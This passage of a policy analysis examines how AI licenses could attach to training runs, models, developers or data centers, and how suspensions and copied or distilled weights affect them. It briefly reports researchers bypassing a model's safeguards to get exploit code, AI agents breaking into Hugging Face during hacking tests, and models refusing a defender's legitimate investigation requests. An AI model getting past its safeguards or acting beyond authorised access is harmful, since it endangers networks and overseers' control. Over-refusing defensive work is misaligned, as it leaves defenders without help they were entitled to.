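The most serious objection is that training might not stay in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two developments that pose different problems for a regulator. Large companies can divide a run among several of their own data centers, and groups of volunteers can train a model together over the internet.

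Both were difficult until recently because chips training a model together needed fast connections. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips exchange changes to the weights several times per second. Newer methods let each group of chips train alone for a while and then send a compressed summary of what changed.

Google researchers are working on distributed training for companies. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which a failure at one site need not stop the others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes the results, reporting that the researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters (learned numbers) across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. This method used 236 times less bandwidth than conventional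 synchronized training and matched the quality of training in one data center, according to the same summary.

A data center license could cover a training run split across several sites if the law counted their computation together. Suppose a company divides a run of 10^26 operations equally among ten data centers. Each performs 10^25, so a rule applied to each site separately could miss the run, though each site would still be a large building with a known owner. Operators would have to report when their chips were working on the same job as chips at another site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a far larger run could use 10 gigawatts across about a dozen sites, but Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centers first.

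Volunteer training is a greater challenge to licensing a place, although the runs so far are small. The compute estimates in the table use a standard rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. The last column shows how long the 50,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples would take to do the same number of operations.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Estimated operations | Time on 50,000 chips |
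|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 | 20 minutes |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1.6 hours |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 | 2.6 hours |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 2.6 × 10^22 | 9 minutes |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these runs. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave without approval. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, compressed its changes by a factor of more than 146, and uploaded them to commercial cloud storage. A validator program scored the contributions and rejected poor ones, and a blockchain coordinated payments for useful work. The finished model scored 67.1 percent on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for a 2023 Meta model of similar size, but did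 somewhat worse than the Meta model on several other tests.

Covenant-72B is an impressive result for a group connected by ordinary internet links, but its training run used about a twentieth of the European threshold of 10^25 operations and less than half a percent of 10^26. It took about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which came out in late 2024. If volunteer runs kept growing eightfold every 16 months, they would reach 10^26 operations in the second half of 2029. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, and frontier developers will be using more compute by then.

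Each Covenant participant was expected to have at least eight B200 chips, equivalent to about 18 H100s, so under MIRI's draft every one of them would have needed a declared facility. INTELLECT-1's contributors would not have needed one if chips were counted site by site, because its 112 H100s were spread over 14 groups of eight.

The Pluralis-8B run would be the hardest to license. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained the model over 40 days. That works out to about 7.5 × 10^15 useful operations per second, roughly the output of eight of the data center chips in the earlier examples. At that speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take more than 400 years.

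Its design matters more than its size because each computer held only part of the model, so no participant ever had all the weights. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way to keep anyone from assembling them later. Splitting the weights protects the model against theft, but it leaves the regulator with no site to inspect and no single company that holds the model. MIRI's definition of a cluster includes chips "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are, so the treaty would cover such a network in theory, but officials would have to find the people who organized the run and make them the license holders.

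The controls could also be built into the chips. Aguirre suggests that manufacturers could limit how much computing a chip does before it needs a new authorization, or which other chips it can connect to. The license would then still apply to chips that left the data center. MIRI's draft cites an estimate of two to five years to develop controls that could withstand a capable government, and installing them on existing chips would take longer.

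## Which license can be suspended without stopping the wrong things

When a regulator finds a fault in an AI system, it needs to stop the dangerous activity quickly and leave everything else running. How well it can do that depends largely on what the license attaches to.

### Four tests of a clean suspension

A well-targeted suspension stops the dangerous activity and little else. A suspension can stop too much, such as a sound product that shares an owner with the faulty one, or too little, so that the faulty product stays in use under another name or at another address.

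A popular model answers requests around the clock, so even a few hours' delay in suspending it matters. The speed of a suspension depends mostly on how many parties have to act. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers much sooner than a regulator can find and notify twenty companies that run versions of it.

The regulator should be able to check the suspension without relying on the holder's word. Anyone can send a request to a public model and see whether it responds. Internal use is harder to check, because engineers could keep running the model for months unless the regulator had access to the logs or an inspector on site.

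Finally, the suspension should be reversible, because an official who expects a suspension to ruin a company will hesitate to order one. The license holder should know what it has to fix and be able to resume where it left off. Even so, it may permanently lose customers who move to a competitor.

### One fault and four licenses

Suppose a developer sells models A and B, and runs both in its own data center and in space it rents from a cloud company. It has licensed a fine-tuned version of A to a medical software firm, which runs it on the firm's own servers. The developer is also training model C in its own data center. Testers then discover that A will write working attacks on hospital networks if a user phrases the request in a certain way.

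| License suspended | What stops | What continues | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model license for A | A at both sites, and the partner's version if the license extends to it | B and the training of C | The partner's customers |
| Developer license | A, B and the training of C | The partner's version, unless the partner's permission depends on the developer's | Everyone who uses B |
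| Permit for C's training run | The training of C | A, B and the partner's version | Nobody, but the fault stays on sale |
| License for the developer's own data center | A and B at that site, and the training of C | A and B in the rented space, and the partner's version | Some of B's users, if the rented space cannot handle them all |
| License for the rented data center | A and B at that site | A, B and the training of C in the developer's data center, and the partner's version | Every other tenant of the building |

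Suspending the model license works best here, but only if the fault is in A alone. A may have learned the behavior from training data that also went into B, or the weak point may be a filter that screens requests to both models. The regulator would have to run the same tests on B to know whether suspending A's license was the right response.

The law would also need a rule for the partner's version. The partner would lose its permission when A does if it holds something like aviation's supplemental type certificate, but the regulator would have to issue a second order if the partner holds a separate license. Fine-tuning may have removed the fault or made it worse, and nobody will know without testing it, so the safer default is to stop the partner's version too until the partner shows that it lacks the fault.

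A suspension may also be slow to lift, because developers often repair a model by training it further, and the result may need fresh approval. If the ordinary review took four months, A would stay off the market for that long even if engineers fixed the fault in a week. The regulator could let A return once it passed the automated safety tests and have human experts do the slower tests afterward.

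Suspending the developer license takes B away from its customers even though B is sound. But the FAA can stop one aircraft without grounding the whole airline, because the airline's operations specifications list every aircraft it may fly. An AI regulator could likewise remove A from a list of approved models attached to the developer's license. It could also suspend one practice, such as running hacking tests on a network connected to the internet. Suspending the whole license would make sense if the regulator no longer trusted the company, for example because managers had hidden test results.

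Closing the developer's own data center would not stop A, because the developer could send A's requests to the rented space instead, and customers might notice only slower answers. To stop A through data center licenses, the regulator would have to close both sites and the partner's servers, which would also stop B and C. The advantage of a data center license is that the operator of a rented site can carry out an order the developer refuses to obey, and a power meter will show whether the chips have stopped. The regulator could also order the operator to end one customer's jobs and leave the other tenants alone.

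A's training permit expired when its training ended, so the regulator could not suspend it. Suspending C's permit would make sense only if C were likely to inherit the fault, for instance because it was learning from text that A had generated. That suspension would be easy to reverse, because training could resume from a saved checkpoint.

### Aircraft and reactors that regulators stopped

On May 25, 1979, an engine tore away from the wing of an American Airlines DC-10 taking off from Chicago, and 273 people died. On June 6 the FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate, which grounded every U.S. DC-10. Investigators found that the airline's mechanics had cracked the structure holding the engine by removing both together with a forklift, instead of taking the engine off first. Airlines that had never used this shortcut still could not fly their DC-10s until the FAA lifted the suspension on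 July 13.

That makes the suspension look too broad, but investigators also criticized the design. The structure was vulnerable to damage during maintenance, and when the engine tore away, it cut lines the pilots needed to keep control. The FAA could not have known in early June how much of the blame belonged to the design rather than the mechanics. An AI regulator would often face the same uncertainty in the first days after an accident.

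The FAA also barred foreign DC-10s from American airspace, even after European governments had allowed theirs to fly again. Airlines sued, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against the FAA in *British Caledonian Airways v. Bond* (1981). An international convention requires countries to recognize each other's airworthiness certificates as long as the standards behind them meet an agreed minimum. No such treaty covers AI models, so Congress could let a regulator keep a foreign model off the American market. If governments ever agree to recognize each other's model licenses, they should settle beforehand whether one of them may act alone in an emergency.

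After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the FAA issued an emergency order on March 13, 2019, that barred U.S. airlines from flying the 737-8 and 737-9 anywhere and foreign airlines from flying them in the United States. It left the type certificate in place. Every 737 since the 1960s shares that certificate, so suspending it would have grounded thousands of older aircraft that did not have the faulty software. Airlines could still get permission to move the grounded aircraft without passengers. The FAA lifted the order on November 18, 2020, and required new flight-control software and additional pilot training.

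The 737 order shows that a regulator can license a broad object and halt a narrower activity. This approach would also work for a model license that covered several versions of A. If only the version with access to a programming environment were dangerous, the regulator could stop that version and leave the license in force.

On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down its Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. No equipment had failed. The company retrained its operators and replaced senior managers, and the first reactor did not restart until 1989. The order did not apply to Limerick, the company's other nuclear plant. That spared Limerick's customers a shutdown, but if the cause was poor management at headquarters, the NRC had stopped only one of the two plants under that management.

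### The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that led it to withdraw both.

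The letter was an "is informed" notice, which BIS uses to tell a particular company, without public rulemaking, that it now needs an export license. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic needed a license to send either model abroad, to transfer it within or between foreign countries, or to release it to a foreign person inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

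The license requirement therefore attached to transactions with foreigners involving two named models. It did not forbid Americans to use either one, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everybody because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The order was very badly targeted by person, though fairly well targeted by product, since Anthropic's other models stayed available.

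A report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards triggered the directive. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic later reported that eight other models, including some less capable ones, could produce the same demonstration.

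The government saw the bypass as much more serious. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks said it could make a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Most of the technical evidence that Anthropic's fault was minor comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in saying so, but anyone with access to the other models can check whether they produce the same code.

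Anthropic withdrew both models within hours of the order. Outsiders could check the public shutdown by trying to use Fable, but they could not see whether foreign employees still had access. Barring those employees could also have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The shutdown also took the models away from people who defend computer networks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter urging Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security. The think tank CEPA argued that an order meant to stop attackers had hurt defenders.

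The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26, it exempted a list of trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick said he had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The June 26 letter did not lift any restrictions on Fable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first, to vetted users. This order was sensible, but it suggests that the government could have exempted those users from the start.

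Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says it blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1, after the models had been unavailable to most users for nearly three weeks.

The June 12 letter was to stay in force until BIS replaced it, and it did not list conditions for Anthropic to meet. The suspension was reversible because both sides wanted a settlement. A smaller company with less influence in Washington might have waited much longer.

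The legal basis was doubtful too. The letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but its restrictions applied to foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that someone who types a question into Fable never receives its weights, design or source code. BIS had previously treated such remote access to software as outside export law, and the House passed a bill in January to cover it, which suggests that existing law did not.

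Export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The same logic applies to the best counterargument, that a foreign laboratory could distill Fable by asking it huge numbers of questions, so access might eventually transfer the technology. A theoretical chance of copying the model should not turn every answer into an export. A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the order.

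Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the controls had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Officials used it because no law gave them a specific power to halt a model, a power that several bills would create.

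### What the bills would halt

The *FRONTIER Act*, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, is the most detailed proposal with a public text. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a frontier model if that activity presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model would materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

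An order could cover part of an activity, such as access by certain people, for certain purposes or through certain channels. In the worked case, the secretary could stop A from answering questions about network security and leave its other uses alone. The order would have to identify the models, explain where the danger came from and state the conditions for ending the halt. Lutnick's letter did not state those conditions.

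The order would cover versions of A made by fine-tuning, rounding off the weights or merging A with another model, unless the secretary decided otherwise. It would also bind anyone who knew about the order and acted together with the developer. The medical software firm would probably have to stop using its version, since it runs that version under a contract with the developer. An independent company with its own copy might not have to stop.

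C is a harder case. The order would extend to any model "developed after service of the order" that had learned in substantial part from A's outputs. C was already in training when the order arrived, so lawyers could argue about whether it was developed before or after. The secretary could avoid the argument by naming C in the order, but only after finding that work on C itself presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

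The secretary could issue a provisional order before making a full finding. The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip both if the danger was too imminent to wait. The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days. The secretary could replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, renewable on a new finding.

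Except on constitutional claims, a developer could challenge only a final order in court, so it might wait about six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. The June suspension, which lasted 18 days from the first letter to the last, would have ended before one provisional order expired. But the developer would at least have had a written basis for the order and the right to see the information behind it at a hearing.

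The threshold in the bill might also have prevented the June suspension. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk counts help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", so Anthropic would have had a strong defense if other companies' models could write the same exploit.

The FRONTIER Act would be the only legal basis, even for the president, for halting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce might still be able to send another letter like the one in June, because its stated ground was the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could claim that narrower ground again. Congress could prevent this by covering any order whose effect is to take a frontier model off the market, whatever reason officials give.

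Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, co-sponsored by Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let Homeland Security limit or shut down a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. To address how quickly a model could be shut down, the bill would also require companies to build the means of doing so or face a penalty of up to $2 million a day. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day, twice the maximum civil penalty in the FRONTIER Act.

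Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a third approach in September. Their draft would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). The negotiators had not published a text or agreed how much power the government should have. A power only to block releases would come too late for A, which is already on sale, but it could stop C.

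Anthropic has also written a bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill uses much the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as the FRONTIER Act, but the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt anything, and no other agency could suspend a model at all. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the text as an early, private draft.

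Anthropic's experience in June gives it a reason to want a judge involved, and also a commercial interest in making halts difficult. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Going to court first can be quick, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. The larger obstacle is that officials know least on the first day, when they would already need persuasive evidence.

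*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a compromise in which emergency orders take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to grant an extension. Under this rule, the June order would have ended on the evening of June 15 unless Commerce had gone to court.

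| Proposal | Who decides | Could it stop A, already on sale? | Could it stop C, still in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce secretary | Yes | Yes, if the training itself poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Yes, in an emergency the rules cover | Depends on the agency's rules |
| Senate draft (September) | Government, with a challenge in federal court | No, if the power covers only releases | Only at release |
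| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Yes | Probably not until someone uses it |
| ARI's blueprint | Senior officials, then a court after 72 hours | Yes | Yes |

All five would mainly halt a model or what a developer does with it, and none relies on closing a data center or suspending a company's entire business. These halts are mostly narrow, although the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary name several models in one order.

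### Whether a narrow halt would be enough

Supporters of narrow halts argue that officials would be willing to use them. Suspending all of a leading developer's models would interrupt hospitals, banks and government offices, and the developer would know that officials were reluctant to do that. Even the June order, which left Anthropic's other models running, brought protests within days. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban on a frontier model could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

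Suspending one model's license may not address the cause of an incident. The Hugging Face breach involved a released OpenAI model as well as the unreleased one, and stopping either would have left the company free to run the same kind of hacking test with another. According to Roll Call, OpenAI responded by strengthening its protections around future training and evaluations, which is a change in company practice. A developer license with conditions on testing would fit that problem better than a model license.

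The June case suggests the opposite. If Anthropic's account is right, one product had a weakness in its filters, and a new classifier fixed it without any change in how the company trained or tested its other models. Even suspending Mythos looks unnecessary. Two incidents cannot show which pattern is more common, especially when the developers supplied most of the facts.

For each serious incident, the regulator could publicly record whether the developer had to change the weights, a filter, a company procedure or the security of a building. If nearly every repair affected only one model, the power to suspend individual models would be enough. If many repairs changed company procedures, the regulator would need the power to suspend a practice across all of a developer's models.

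Shutdown drills would provide a different kind of evidence. A regulator could order a developer to withdraw one model for an hour on a quiet night, and record how long each site and partner took to comply and which unrelated services failed. It could repeat the drill with all the developer's models. Customers might cope better than officials fear if the developer sent their requests to an older model, as Anthropic does when Fable's new classifier blocks a request. But an older model cannot replace a newer one for every use, and a hospital's software might fail unexpectedly.

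Neither method shows whether officials would dare to use a broad power in a real emergency. The best evidence would be a record of the orders they considered and rejected, with their reasons. The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to send Congress every emergency order within three days and to report on the use of the power twice a year. It would not require a record of rejected orders, so Congress could not tell whether officials had left a broad power unused because they didn't need it or because they were afraid to use it.

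## Which license still works after a model is copied

A halt order works if whoever receives it controls the copies. In the example of model A, the developer and the medical software firm held all of them, so a regulator had to deal with only two companies. Someone who stole the weights, or downloaded them from a public website, might be impossible to find.

### Why aircraft are easier to trace than weights

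Regulators can apply the approval of an aircraft design to every aircraft built from it, because each one has its own certificate, an entry in the FAA's registry and a registration mark on the outside, and nobody can build another without a factory. When the FAA finds a dangerous fault in a design, it issues an airworthiness directive, which orders owners to inspect or repair every affected aircraft. Owners may not fly an aircraft that doesn't comply, and mechanics, airports and insurers all have a chance to notice.

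A 600-gigabyte weights file takes eight minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. The original stays where it was, so the owner may never learn about the theft. A hash would identify the copy only if the regulator obtained the file and nobody had changed any number in it.

### Whom each license binds

The table shows whom each license would bind if the law had no special rule for copies. The last row assumes that the rival developer is located, or wants to sell, in a country where the license applies.

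| Where the copy is | Model license | Developer license | Training-run permit | Data center license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers | Developer | Developer | Nobody, because it has expired | Operator of the site |
| With an authorized partner | Developer, and the partner if the license extends to it | Developer | Nobody | Operator of the partner's site, if it is large enough |
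| With a thief | Nobody who has the copy | Victim of the theft, for poor security | Nobody | Any licensed site that rents chips to the thief |
| Published for download | Publisher | Publisher | Nobody | Large sites that sell access to the model |
| Distilled into a rival's model | Rival, if its model needs a license | Rival, if it is large enough | Rival, if its training run is large enough | Operator of the site where the rival trains |

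In the first row, the developer may run thousands of copies at a dozen sites, but its own software starts and stops them all, so one order to the developer covers every copy.

A partner with its own copy is harder to control because the developer can't switch that copy off. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that an international AI project could send weights securely to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, much as an enrichment plant supplies low-enriched uranium to power stations. Monitors would check that the recipients did not copy the weights or give the model dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it.

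Without such a license, the developer has to rely on its contract with the partner. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that copyright requires a human author, so weights probably don't qualify, although courts have not settled the question. This matters when a file is passed on, because a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, while copyright binds everyone who has a copy. Trade secret law gives the developer some protection, but only while the weights stay secret.

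Two well-known leaks began with authorized recipients. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In early 2024 the French developer Mistral said an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Mistral had marked the file, so it could recognize the leaked copy but not recall it.

There is less public evidence about theft by governments. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said after the November election that it was "entirely possible" that China was stealing weights from American companies, but he gave no evidence of it. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a company may not notice a theft and has little reason to announce one.

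When a model is stolen, only the license held by the company it was stolen from is useful, and it can't bring the weights back. Suspending that license might make companies hide thefts, so the law should treat a company more leniently if it reports a theft promptly.

### How many chips a copy needs

A data center license might still limit what a thief or a stranger can do with the weights, since the model has to run somewhere. The memory a model needs determines the minimum hardware for running it. A model with one trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter, and half that at four bits. The table divides those sizes by the memory of each of three Nvidia accelerators, the specialized chips that run large models.

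| Accelerator | Memory | Needed at one byte per parameter | Needed at four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 gigabytes | 13 | 7 |
| B200 | 192 gigabytes | 6 | 3 |
| B300 | 288 gigabytes | 4 | 2 |

These are minimums, because the chips also need room for the text they are processing. For example, Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in January 2026, has about one trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token, according to its specifications. Most of the weights come at four bits, and the download is about 600 gigabytes. The model just fits in the 640 gigabytes of memory on a standard server with eight H100s.

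At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the eight chips would cost about $250,000 to buy. Renting them at the assumed $2 an hour each would cost $16 an hour. A criminal group or a small company could afford that.

The government's newest threshold is far above this. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule that requires a license to supply advanced chips to some foreign data centers. The rule applies to data centers that provide companies from China and other restricted countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts that threshold to 758 H100s or 223 B300s.

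| Threshold | Size in H100s | Copies that fit at one byte | Copies that fit at four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| BIS rule of November 2026 | 758 | 58 | 108 |
| Site that can finish 10^26 operations in a year | About 3,200 | About 250 | About 460 |

Even MIRI's threshold, the strictest of the three, would let someone run a copy without declaring the site. Newer chips make this easier. Four B300s have 1,152 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1,280 for 16 H100s, and perform about as many operations as 14 H100s. They could hold the trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter while staying below both of MIRI's limits.

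MIRI derived its threshold from the time needed for training, and BIS wanted its threshold to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing abroad. Neither set it to catch a single copy of a model. The BIS rule also doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, as National Law Review explains.

A facility license can therefore limit how many people a copied model serves, because a company with millions of customers needs many chips. It can't prevent a small group from running one copy. A threshold of eight chips would cover many such groups, but it would also require thousands of universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses to get licenses. Users with smaller models or newer chips would still fall below it.

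### Published weights

A model license loses most of its effect once the developer publishes the weights. The regulator can still punish the developer for breaking a condition, or order it to take down the file, but neither step affects people who have already downloaded the weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that users can remove a published model's safety training and run it on their own hardware, where the developer cannot monitor them. Anthropic, by contrast, was able to ban accounts that had misused Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work, because every request went through its servers.

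The decision to publish the weights is therefore the last a license can control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers, with more openness for those that developers have shown to be safe. A regulator could adopt this by approving a model for use on the developer's servers and requiring a second approval to publish the weights. For the second approval, the regulator should assume that somebody will remove the safeguards.

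Refusing approval to release a model's weights can hurt defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because Claude Opus and Fable had misclassified its requests as an attack and refused them, according to CBS News. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Cloud providers and chip makers profit when customers run their own models, but the Hugging Face case supports the companies' argument.

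Refusing one developer a license may also achieve little if another soon publishes a model that is as good. *Beyond the Binary* says open-weight models catch up with closed ones "in only a few months". In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months, and that December the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to eight months. Those estimates are about a year old and describe general ability. A model can be close to the frontier in programming and much further behind in biology, or the reverse.

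More recently, Moonshot has said that its newest open-weight model, Kimi K3, trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, but that it did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

If open-weight models lag by about three months, a final halt order under the FRONTIER Act, which lasts 90 days, would expire at about the time one with similar abilities appeared. The halt would still give hospitals and software companies three months to repair known weaknesses. Extending it would help less, unless the regulator could also stop others from publishing similar models.

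### Rival models trained on the outputs

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this. It alleges that since at least late 2024 they have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests. Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

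The advisory says these campaigns are the core of the companies' development strategy, but billions of tokens are a small amount of training text. Ten billion would be less than one percent of the 1.1 trillion tokens used to train Covenant-72B, the volunteer-built model. The copied text probably matters most in post-training, where a modest number of good examples can change a model a lot. That fits the advisory's list of what the companies sought, which includes reasoning, software engineering and fine-tuning examples.

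The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. At an assumed $20 per million tokens, though, ten billion tokens would cost only $200,000. The companies saved money mainly by not developing the abilities themselves.

The advisory says that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, more than six months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later updates to R1 and V3, but their list of models is not reliable evidence about the original R1.

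The claim about Kimi K3 matters more for licensing. According to the agencies, Moonshot trained it with significant data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9. The advisory appeared in September, so Moonshot had about three months at most to collect the data and train on it, and Fable was offline for nearly three weeks of that time. Suspending Fable's license today would stop Moonshot from collecting more answers, but it would not affect K3 or the answers Moonshot had already saved.

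Fable's license would not cover K3, a separate model developed by Moonshot. A regulator would need some power over Moonshot. It could bar K3 from the American market, but it could not stop training in China. An American rival is easier to regulate. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models* (2026) reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. A domestic model or developer license would apply to xAI wherever its training data came from.

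A license could require the original developer to look for distillation. Help Net Security lists warning signs, such as accounts that run all day and night or new subscriptions that immediately reach their usage limits. However, the Chinese companies buy access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where the requests come from, and they spread their requests over many accounts and cloud services. So a duty to verify customers would have to cover the resellers and cloud companies too.

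The agencies also advise developers to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A license should not require this without safeguards, because developers will sometimes suspect the wrong customer. A hospital that runs its software all night could look like a distiller, and it would not know that it was getting worse answers. Blocking the account and allowing an appeal would be safer.

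### Licensing possession of the weights

One proposed fix is to require a license to hold the weights of a dangerous model, whoever trained it. American law already requires authorization to acquire, possess, use or transfer enriched uranium or plutonium, and a supplier has to check that the recipient's license covers the shipment.

A rule like this would work fairly well for closed models. Only the developer, its cloud providers and a few partners hold the weights, so a regulator could keep a list of them and inspect each one. The rule would also make prosecution easier, since the government would have to prove only that a company knowingly held the file without a license, not who stole it.

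Nuclear safeguards depend on accounting. Inspectors weigh the material and compare the result with the records, so they can tell if five kilograms are missing. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so there is no loss to detect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says that open-weight models resemble encryption more than centrifuges for this reason, and concludes that governments should control hardware instead. It proposes keeping logs of computing, modeled on nuclear material accounting, and examining unusual activity more closely. Such logs could reveal a large training run, but eight chips running a downloaded model would be hard to pick out.

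If a model's weights are already public, requiring a license to possess them would make everyone who had downloaded them an offender. Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry about personal liberty applies most strongly here, because enforcement would mean searching private computers. In the United States, the law would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and publishers would claim the same protection for weights. The outcome is uncertain because people write and read source code but not weights.

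### The export control on weights

The United States briefly had a license requirement for weights themselves. In January 2025, BIS added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The control covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. Exporters would have needed a license for every country, and BIS would normally have refused one outside a list of favored destinations. BIS believed no model yet met the criteria.

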